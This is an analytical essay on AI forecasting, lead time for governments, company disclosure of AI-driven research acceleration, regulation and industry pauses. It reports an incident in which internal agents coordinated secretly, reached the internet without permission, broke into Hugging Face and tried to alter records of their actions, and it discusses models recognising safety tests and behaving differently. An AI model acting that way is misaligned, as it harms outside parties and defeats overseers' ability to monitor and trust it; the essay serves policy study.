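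The last of these was a direct step toward the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros all lie on a particular line. Mathematicians already knew that the zeros lie less than 1/2 away from it, and the new work reduced this bound to 3/8. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told the Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, that the October result was "a colossal shock" and that the November one was several orders of magnitude more shocking. Tao's remark about 2050 came after the October result. So experts who knew that the field was changing quickly still didn't project that change six weeks ahead.

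Forecasters had little data to extrapolate from. No AI system had resolved a famous open problem before May 2026, so extending that record would have predicted no such result. Olympiad scores did follow a trend, but nobody knew what score would indicate the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. If the proof had been a dangerous capability, officials who started preparing after the Olympiad gold would have finished 11 months too late.

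A few people did much better. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet $200 at even odds that somebody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and won. But a correct bet is little use as a warning if nobody can tell beforehand which bettors to follow. After the proof, the chance given by one prediction market that somebody would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week. Zvi thinks the old figure was too low and the new one is an overreaction.

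People still disagree about how much the proof reveals about other kinds of work. Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI, and he expects the methods to work on anything with a definite test, including AI research. Understanding AI says he may be right, but also that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

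### Planning for a wide range of dates

If forecasts can be wrong by years in either direction, planning around one date makes little sense. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Informed experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and many are very uncertain themselves. Early in 2026 Kokotajlo, known for his short timelines, gave a 10% chance that AI would match top experts within about a year and a 10% chance that this would take more than 25 years. Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% range of three to a hundred years away.

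Ord warns against using uncertainty as an excuse to pick whichever plausible date is most convenient. He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because by then only crude measures will be left. He wants governments to give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify, because they would be least prepared for it.

The table subtracts the 27-month delay from the dates by which each of the three forecasters, in August, gave a 10% and a 50% chance of an automated coder. The resulting dates depend heavily on which part of a forecast's range officials use.

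| Forecaster | 10% date | Latest start | 50% date | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | October 2024 | November 2027 | August 2025 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | October 2024 | January 2029 | October 2026 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | March 2025 | January 2030 | October 2027 |

Which column to use depends on how the burden of preparing compares with the harm of being caught unprepared. If the harm is 10 times the burden, preparation is worthwhile once the chance of needing it passes 10%. On all three forecasts, officials should then have started by March 2025. If the harm is only twice the burden, the chance has to reach 50%, and on Lifland's dates they could have waited until October 2027. Drafting a law or training inspectors is closer to the first case, while halting a large industry is closer to the second.

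Acting too early does more harm when people give up something slow and valuable. Ord's examples are new research fields, doctorates and organisations, which often take five years or more to produce results. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. A five-year project would then have an 80% chance of finishing in time, so even if it did no good when late, it would be the better choice if it did more than 1.25 times as much good as a quick one. The AI Futures Project later gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts before 2028, which would raise that threshold to between 1.5 and 2.9 times for a project due at the end of 2027.

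False alarms also reduce trust in later warnings. Ord expects critics to treat *AI 2027* as discredited if 2027 passes quietly, despite its stated uncertainty. Anthropic faces a similar risk. Amodei said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that the company's early-2027 forecast would prove clearly false by mid-2027. If officials impose costly emergency measures based on such a forecast and nothing happens, they may find it harder to act on the next warning, even if it is right.

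In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He therefore considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback.

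## Whether people outside AI companies would see the signs

The AI Futures Project moved its dates in November largely because METR had seen data that Anthropic normally keeps private. Until then, forecasters had to work from released models and whatever the companies chose to publish. The officials in the earlier examples face the same difficulty, because their 24 months begin with a sign they can observe. If the sign first appears inside a company, part of that time passes before they know about it.

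### From internal use to release

AI companies use new models in their own research before they release them. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), adds that a company may keep its best model to itself for longer as the model becomes more valuable for research. The report describes the information that companies volunteer as patchy. Companies have little reason to spend money collecting the figures, some of which would help competitors, and a company looking for investors may publish only what supports its pitch.

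METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, covers three models that Anthropic had not released, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October respectively, so Model 2 had been finished for at least three months without being released. METR also lists a model from 2022 that Anthropic has never released.

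A three-month gap between models may represent much less than three months of progress in ability. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous user dprkay (2026) points out that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates on METR's graph as two public models. dprkay infers that the internal and public models with matching dates are versions of the same underlying model. The internal versions scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher on Anthropic's capabilities index, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. The pairing is a guess from a graph, and it doesn't cover Model 4, the newest of the three internal models.

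How much the gap matters depends on where the danger arises. If the danger is customers misusing a model, both the sign and the danger reach the public on release, so officials lose no warning time. If the danger is a company losing control of a system it uses internally, the gap delays the sign but not the danger. A three-month gap would then leave the officials in the example with 21 months instead of 24, and they would finish six months late instead of three.

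An incident in 2026 showed that AI systems can affect outsiders before release. As Chan and colleagues describe it, OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to do in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The break-in may have been Hugging Face's first sign of what these agents could do.

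Outsiders who test even a released model on a small budget will underestimate what its developer can do with it. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quoted by thezvi, estimates that companies use something like 10,000 times as much compute with their own models as the public does.

### The trend without the internal models

Leaving out unreleased models also changes the apparent pace of progress. The table applies several readings of Anthropic's index to a capability that is 24 months away at the old pace.

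| Models included and assumption | Pace compared with the old trend | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Public models only, with Claude Mythos Preview as a one-off step | 1 | 24 months |
| Models in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | 14 months |
| Newer unreleased models as well (METR) | 1.9 | 12.6 months |
| Newer unreleased models as well, with a jump at Mythos Preview (dprkay) | 1.63 | 14.7 months |

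Adding the newest models to Anthropic's estimate shortens the lead time by only about six weeks. They also make the first row much harder to defend. Anyone who relied on that row before November would have planned on nearly twice as much time. dprkay thinks the pace recently reached twice the old rate, after being closer to 1.5 times that rate for much of 2026. If so, the speed-up is newer than METR's straight line suggests and may still be growing.

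### Two camps and the same data

CSET's report came out of a closed workshop in July 2025 with people from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Participants disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion was, but broadly agreed that it was possible and that governments should start preparing. Toner and colleagues warn of "major strategic surprise". They say research could accelerate enormously inside the companies with few visible effects until the resulting systems began operating outside and suddenly had a very large impact.

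Participants with strong views fell into two camps. One expected AI to quickly become far more capable than people at everything, while the other expected progress to level off while AI was still worse than people in some important areas. Each camp could explain away evidence that seemed to favour the other. For example, when models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress saw a limit on general intelligence, but people who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools and predicted that better ones would quickly solve the problem.

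The same thing happens with figures on automation. Suppose that AI's share of a company's research rises from 25% to 50%, then 75%, and that AI does its share instantly. Research can then go at most 1.3, 2 and 4 times as fast, respectively. One camp expects the share to reach 100%. The other thinks AI has taken the tasks easiest to define and check, so it won't automate the last 25% and research will never go more than four times as fast. Both camps would have predicted all the figures so far and disagree only about the next one. Toner and colleagues add that there may be little evidence about the hardest work, such as choosing a research direction, until shortly before AI automates it.

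METR's experience partly supports this. METR had far better data than anyone at the workshop, and still found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. But the data did change minds at METR, whose team, according to thezvi, had not expected substantial acceleration. Better access settled most of the argument about whether AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, but left open how far the speed-up would go. Even that partial answer helps officials see how much time they have already lost.

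Workshop participants also disagreed about what would happen outside the companies. Some thought AI that could automate AI research would be good at most other things too. Others expected it to need new data, or slow trial and error, in each field. In that case, large effects elsewhere would come some time after automated research, and Toner and colleagues say this delay could give governments time to act. Governments could use that time only if they knew AI research had been automated.

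### What redaction does to a warning

Anthropic gave METR access on the condition that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended on it. METR could also share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the full report, which thezvi puts at about 100 pages. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Anthropic also withheld a few items from METR itself, and the interviews excluded especially sensitive topics.

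A conclusion without evidence can still warn people who trust its source, as people trusted the person in the safety vest in Grace's example, but it is much less useful for persuading sceptics. For instance, dprkay quotes an Anthropic researcher whose favoured interpretation appears in METR's report only as "[redacted non-AI factor]". Readers know that the researcher preferred an explanation other than AI, but they can't judge whether it is a good one. An official who already doubts that AI is speeding up research can cite this line, and outsiders can't rebut it without knowing what the factor is.

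The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report described AI's effect on research speed differently, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentator's account. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

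The distinction mattered because Anthropic's own threshold was 2. KSL reports METR's judgement that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's correction came about 12 weeks later. The error understated acceleration, whereas a company courting investors might be expected to overstate it. Outsiders therefore can't correct for selective publication by assuming that companies always exaggerate.

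A report can be impossible for outsiders to check even when nothing in it has been redacted. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, found no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on. But the report relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, none of which the public could see in full. METR concluded in its May review that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it missed the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI automated all of it.

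Anthropic said its November redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, McCandlish gave the same reason and added that publishing what drives the speed-up would worsen the risks METR worries about. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and said Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons.

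This is a good reason to hide a training method that rivals could copy, but a much weaker reason to be vague about the size of the speed-up, since a rival who learned that it was near 2 would know almost nothing about how to achieve it. Rivals who learned the number might still invest more in automated research, but by the autumn they were all pursuing it anyway.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, made a broader objection in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra (2026) argues that people are talking about auditing companies before there is anything definite to audit. An accountant can check a company's books in private because accountants agree on how to keep books. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so researchers need to see the evidence to find mistakes and develop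 standards. Her argument also applies to acceleration, since researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine the evidence they had. thezvi thanks Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wants fewer redactions, and suggests that Congress subpoena the company to see the full report.

Some arrangements fall between publishing everything and asking the public to trust the company. For a March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read an unredacted copy and commented on the redactions. Readers still could not see the missing passages, but an independent organization had considered whether removing them was reasonable. For a wider study in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a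 private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the published report. A company that disliked a finding could use this power to withhold evidence for it, even if METR still published the finding.

### Tests that stop giving warning

Full disclosure would help less if models were already scoring near the top of the tests, where scores are less useful for tracking progress. Under the formula behind the capabilities indices, an improvement that raises a score from 50% to 73% would raise a score of 98.2% only to 99.3%, or about one more correct answer in a hundred. Outsiders would see scores barely rise even while the model improved as fast as ever.

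Companies' own safety tests have begun to become less informative. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic's August risk report described its most concrete task-based tests as starting to "saturate", which made the company less confident in its judgement about acceleration. When tests stop being informative, a company has to rely more on staff surveys and its own judgement, which outsiders find harder to check. Harder tests take time to build. In *The situation we are in*, haggstrom quotes an account from inside METR that describes the organisation as badly short of resources and struggling to produce benchmarks fast enough.

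If a model can tell that it is being tested, it may behave differently than it does in ordinary use, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety. Suppose that 10 models in every 100 are dangerous, that a test catches 9 of those 10 if they don't recognise it, and that safe models always pass. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models recognise the test half the time, and behave well whenever they do, that chance rises to about 6%. If they recognise it nine times out of ten, it is about 9%, barely below the 10% chance before the test.

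Training can produce a similar effect without any such recognition. Cotra notes that when a company reports good scores for its models' behaviour, it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or only better at those tests.

### What companies have to report

California, New York and the European Union have written rules on what frontier developers must disclose. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the two state laws, which both focus on published safety plans and accident reports. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The table compares these rules with the reporting that Chan and colleagues proposed in September 2026.

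| Rule or proposal | Main content | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety framework; serious incidents within 15 days; summaries of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | The public for the framework, the state for the rest |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Safety framework; serious incidents within 72 hours | The public for the framework, the state for incidents |
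| EU Code of Practice | Safety framework; a report on each model before its release in the EU; serious incidents | The EU's AI Office |
| Chan and colleagues | How much research AI does; how fast algorithms improve; what limits progress; how the company oversees internal systems; incidents involving them | Governments and outside auditors |

A safety framework describes what a company plans to do, and an incident report describes something that has already gone wrong. Officials can't learn from either how quickly the company is moving towards a dangerous capability. An agency that relied on incident reports would get its first sign from an accident, and a shorter reporting deadline would bring that sign forward only by days.

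Chan and colleagues object that existing rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report. California's law covers internal use but doesn't specify the indicators, so a company can send a summary of its own risk assessment without giving a figure for how much research AI does. Toner and colleagues add that the EU's AI Act may not apply to models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU, which could include most of the models that matter here.

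To judge whether an intelligence explosion is likely, Chan and colleagues say, governments would need to know how companies divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for AI researchers. Current estimates of *r*, the returns to research effort, lack these figures. To notice an explosion starting, governments would need to know the share of research that AI contributes and the pace of improvement. Chan and colleagues also suggest that independent experts could evaluate models before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company as government inspectors do at American nuclear plants. Under their proposal, only companies near the frontier or above some level of capability would face the strictest requirements.

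In October 2026, METR published a proposal for keeping the public better informed about one kind of risk, that people lose control of advanced AI. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, want detailed figures on research to go to governments and auditors. Getting the figures privately can shorten a government's recognition delay, but the government may be unable to pass a law until voters and legislators recognise the signs too.

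In a 2025 comment on the US government's plans for AI, METR recommended measuring how far leading American developers had automated their research. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* recommends that companies disclose dangerous capabilities and explain how they decide when to build more powerful models. It also calls for much stronger whistleblower protection, so that employees could tell the public if a company ignored its own policies.

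The AI Futures Project would go much further. In its *Plan A* scenario, the United States and China regulate frontier AI together, nearly everything that any AI researcher can see is visible to everyone, and anyone can run the same experiments. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that the aim is to let people notice dangerous research and agree to ban it. This would nearly close the gap between insiders and outsiders, but it assumes an agreement that removes the pressure to race. Without one, publishing every method would help the fastest and least careful developers most.

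### The case against wider disclosure

The most serious objection to disclosure is security. An account of how a company doubled its pace would be valuable to rivals and foreign governments, and if they used it, everyone would have less lead time. In its post on unreleased models, METR accepts that transparency sometimes conflicts with security and does not ask companies to share everything.

Disclosure also takes time from the few people qualified to help with it. thezvi quotes METR as believing that the two Anthropic employees who helped it most were the company's best-informed researchers on measuring acceleration. They spent many hours collecting and discussing data, which presumably left them less time for the company's own monitoring. A requirement to repeat such an assessment every few months at every frontier company would take many more people with this expertise than METR now has.

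Commercial harm is harder to weigh, because a company can call almost any figure sensitive. The way a company uses AI in its research may well be among its main advantages, as Toner and colleagues acknowledge. But a company has the most reason to protect that advantage when AI is speeding up its research most, which is also when outsiders most need to know about it.

Some workshop participants with government experience had found companies willing to share information informally, and feared that strict legal duties would give company lawyers more control over what officials hear. A law might also specify indicators that soon became outdated, a real danger when AI's share of Anthropic's research can go from 1% to 26% in five months. But informal sharing depends on a company's goodwill, and the August report shows that even a company willing to invite outsiders in can give the public a misleading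 impression.

Toner and colleagues describe a compromise in which companies would give sensitive details to the government and more general information to the public. The United States could do this through existing voluntary partnerships or, if necessary, the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over industry for national defence. The details could still leak, and officials would need enough expertise to interpret them. But if regulators had received both versions of Anthropic's August report, they could have learned then that the company might already have passed a factor of 2, and Anthropic would not have had to tell its rivals how.

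## How long governments and companies take to respond

Regulators who learn early that AI research is speeding up still need legal powers to respond. The officials in the example take 18 months to create those powers. Real AI laws have taken from one year to more than five.

### From proposal to effect

| Measure | Count starts | Takes effect | Months | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, powers over general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | August 2026 | 64 | Binding |
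| New York's RAISE Act | Bill, March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | Binding |
| California's SB 53 | Bill, January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | Binding |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Governor's signature, July 2026 | January 2027 | About 6 | Binding |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft US bill | Enactment, if Congress passes it | 18 months later for most measures | 18, plus the time in Congress | Binding |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signature, 29 September 2026 | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | 3 to 4 | Voluntary |

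The Illinois count leaves out the time the bill spent in the legislature, and the law's independent audits do not begin until 2028. California's 12-month figure also understates the delay. According to Mondaq's *California Moves To Regulate Frontier AI With A Focus On Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the legislature had already passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024 because he feared it would stifle innovation. Counted from SB 1047's introduction in February 2024, California's response took 23 months, about as long as New York's.

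The European Union took far longer, partly because its law covers much more than frontier models. The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators added some after ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, which they still had time to do because the procedure was slow.

AI changes a great deal in the time it takes to pass a bill. If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in 12 months and about 45-fold in 22. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who takes a day to say hello to another tree.

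The US Congress has yet to pass a law on frontier AI. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft. Because it might have had to go through eight House committees, they split it into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Obernolte calling this "a frustratingly slow process". The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists it as one of three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law by early December.

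Even if Congress had passed the draft SAFE AI Act the week it appeared, most of its measures would not have started until mid-2028. By then, AI would have been able to do tasks that take people a month, even if the length of tasks it could do doubled only every seven months.

### Faster steps

Voluntary agreements are faster because nobody has to pass a law. In the Accord, six companies promised the White House several layers of internal and external checks. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). But the Accord creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), so a company that missed every deadline would break no law. It also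 neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a single method of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so a company could meet every deadline by choosing a lenient auditor.

President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI followed the same pattern. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. Trump signed the order about two months later, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes it as clearly a response to Mythos and similar models. The order asks companies to let the government examine their most capable models before release, but explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. An earlier draft asked for 90 days of access. After industry figures and some of Trump's advisers objected, the final order asked for "up to" 30 days, according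 to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

Binding measures can also be fast if the legal power already exists. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that US export controls forced Anthropic to halt access to two of its models on 12 June, and that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. So most of the delay in the table comes from creating a legal power, while using one may take days. But existing powers may be poorly suited to the danger. Export controls, for example, govern who may receive a technology, which does little to make a developer's internal use of it safer.

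### OpenAI's pause and Amodei's call

A company can change its own plans without waiting for anyone. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while staff did smaller tests. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, the company said it paused because its agents had broken into Hugging Face and because early evidence suggested that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its safety policy. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also moved resources to safety.

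OpenAI took longer to notice the break-in than to act on it. Its researchers took about a week to discover it, according to the Chinese reporter 杨 in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*. The company already had tools that could have detected what the agents intended, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it had not applied them to this test because it underestimated the system. OpenAI then froze some research projects at once. Its new monitoring is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity and adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored work uses, according to another Chinese account, by 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*.

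Outsiders could not check whether the pause achieved its purpose. As 刘 notes, some people suspected the pause was marketing or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly, and outsiders cannot easily distinguish either from real caution.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved group of agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That is too soon for any of the laws in the table that start from a bill. The Accord's deadlines fall within that period but aren't binding.

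Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. In the example, a 12-month delay would turn a response that is three months late into one that is nine months early. At the doubled pace, the officials would still finish three months late.

His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that this step lets others check what Anthropic does but does not slow the company down. The objection is fair, although the later steps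 would be hard to enforce without such checks.

By November, evaluators had started work at Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

Other industry leaders quickly agreed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reported support from OpenAI's Sam Altman and from Elon Musk, who owns xAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. Altman promised to admit evaluators as well. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports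 that Musk also thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse but leave outsiders with fewer signs of any danger inside the companies.

In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help make a slowdown possible. Peter Wildeford told Fortune (2026) that many signatories he had spoken to wanted the means to slow down later rather than a pause.

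Politicians were less receptive. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and that House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation. Yet Trump signed the Accord about two weeks later, so a government may take a modest step without accepting the warning behind it. In *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026), the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie said that people who believed they could control the speed of AI were deluding themselves.

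### Why slowing alone gains little time

Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of the next one and pauses for a year. After three months its rival catches up and carries on, so the world reaches the dangerous capability only three months later than it would have. If all the other companies keep their pace, then

**time gained = the leader's pause or its head start, whichever is shorter**

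A company that isn't leading gains no time for the world by pausing. Likewise, if all American companies slowed together, they could gain at most their head start over the best foreign developer, which is why Amodei combines his proposal with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies would both rather slow down together than race, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. A company that races can take the lead if its rival slows, and avoids falling behind if its rival races. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) quotes a post by Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety staff in September. He wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped in this way,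 and that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place.

A company that slows down alone can lose revenue to its competitors. When OpenAI paused, its investors were already disappointed with its quarterly revenue of $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic. Competitors could avoid this problem by signing an agreement to slow down together, but American antitrust law may forbid one, so Amodei has asked the government for a waiver.

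Slowing down can still be worthwhile for a company whose rivals don't, because pausing reduces the chance of an accident with its own system. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that AI companies invest so little in safety that spending more would serve their own interests. Amodei says that careful companies attract good staff, which pushes rivals to copy them. Both arguments are more convincing for precautions that delay a company by weeks than for those that make it lose its lead.

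### The evidence dilemma

All these decisions depend on how much evidence officials should wait for. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts. AI capabilities improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues deliberately recommend no particular policy.

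There are good reasons to wait. Amodei thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could barely act as agents or deceive anyone. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. An early pause would also have used up political goodwill.

Early rules may also rely on the wrong measure. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. But developers now also improve models by letting them compute for longer when they answer, and this computing doesn't count toward the threshold. California's Department of Technology has to recommend updates to the law's definitions only once a year.

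False alarms can do harm. Anthropic's customers lost access to its best models for nearly three weeks because of the export controls. A needless year-long halt in frontier research could delay every medicine that depends on it. Amodei, who favours slowing down, mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

The argument against waiting for proof of danger is that it may come too late. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable safety testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognise the tests or exploit loopholes in them. In some cases, the first conclusive evidence might therefore be an accident. A government that began drafting a law after the accident would need another year or two, while the danger kept growing.

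The dilemma is less severe for measures that are easy to reverse and do little harm if they prove unnecessary. In 2025, several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards. If the worry was mistaken, the safeguards probably caused legitimate users some inconvenience. A long halt to all frontier training would need much stronger evidence.

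### Measures that start when the evidence arrives

Officials can also debate a measure now and put it into effect once later evidence shows it is needed. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, similarly proposes that all frontier developers pause certain kinds of research and development if tests show that a model has sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The company that found the problem would then not have to slow down alone.

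The table applies the idea to the example, assuming that officials need one month to confirm that a measurement has reached an agreed value and, if the law is already in place, three months to put the response into effect. Three months is about as long as the Accord gives companies to hire auditors.

| What exists before the sign | Recognition and response | Usable warning with 24 months of lead time | Usable warning with 12 months |
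|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 + 18 months | −3 months | −15 months |
| An agreed trigger but no law | 1 + 18 months | +5 months | −7 months |
| A trigger and a law | 1 + 3 months | +20 months | +8 months |

Only the last arrangement gives the officials enough time at the doubled pace. Agreeing on the trigger saves eight months, and passing the law beforehand saves another 15 months.

Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering plans that assume slow progress if AI either completes several-week software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. They would use different evidence for other decisions, such as job losses when deciding how to help workers.

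Both triggers also show how hard it is to be precise. Anthropic's figure of 26% for August counts research that AI led under broad human supervision, and a company could argue for months about whether such work is "substantially automated". The other trigger needs tests that last several weeks. Nearly all the tasks in METR's main set are far shorter, so somebody has to build longer ones before the trigger can be used.

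Under a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it, and the Commerce Department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. This procedure could be quick, but if officials have to wait until a danger is imminent, they will already have lost most of the lead time.

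Requiring a judge does protect companies from political misuse of the power, since a government could otherwise use safety as a pretext for punishing a company it dislikes. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Even a clear trigger achieves little if nobody enforces the response. Under the Accord, for example, a company could legally carry on after an auditor reported a serious problem. Companies may also get the terms changed when they become burdensome, as the cut in government access from 90 days to 30 suggests. OpenAI plans to revise its safety policy after the August pause. The revision may well make the policy stricter, since some of OpenAI's new protections already go beyond it, but OpenAI sets its own thresholds and could also loosen them.

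AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes an adjustable requirement rather than a single threshold. Companies would have to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety research, and the government would adjust the minimum according to measured capabilities. Outside auditors would check how the compute was used, and companies would have to publish nearly all the results so that they could not easily use them to advance capabilities in secret. Because the requirement would change gradually, a misleading test score would set companies back much less than a false alarm that halted training. But gradual adjustment could be too slow if capabilities jumped.

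### What cannot wait for AI's help

Triggers are useful for dangers that somebody has already identified. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, worry that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, with new problems arriving faster than institutions can consider them. At ten times the historical speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

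Some parts of a response also run on fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. During the COVID-19 pandemic, its meeting on the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, a wait that faster research would not have shortened.

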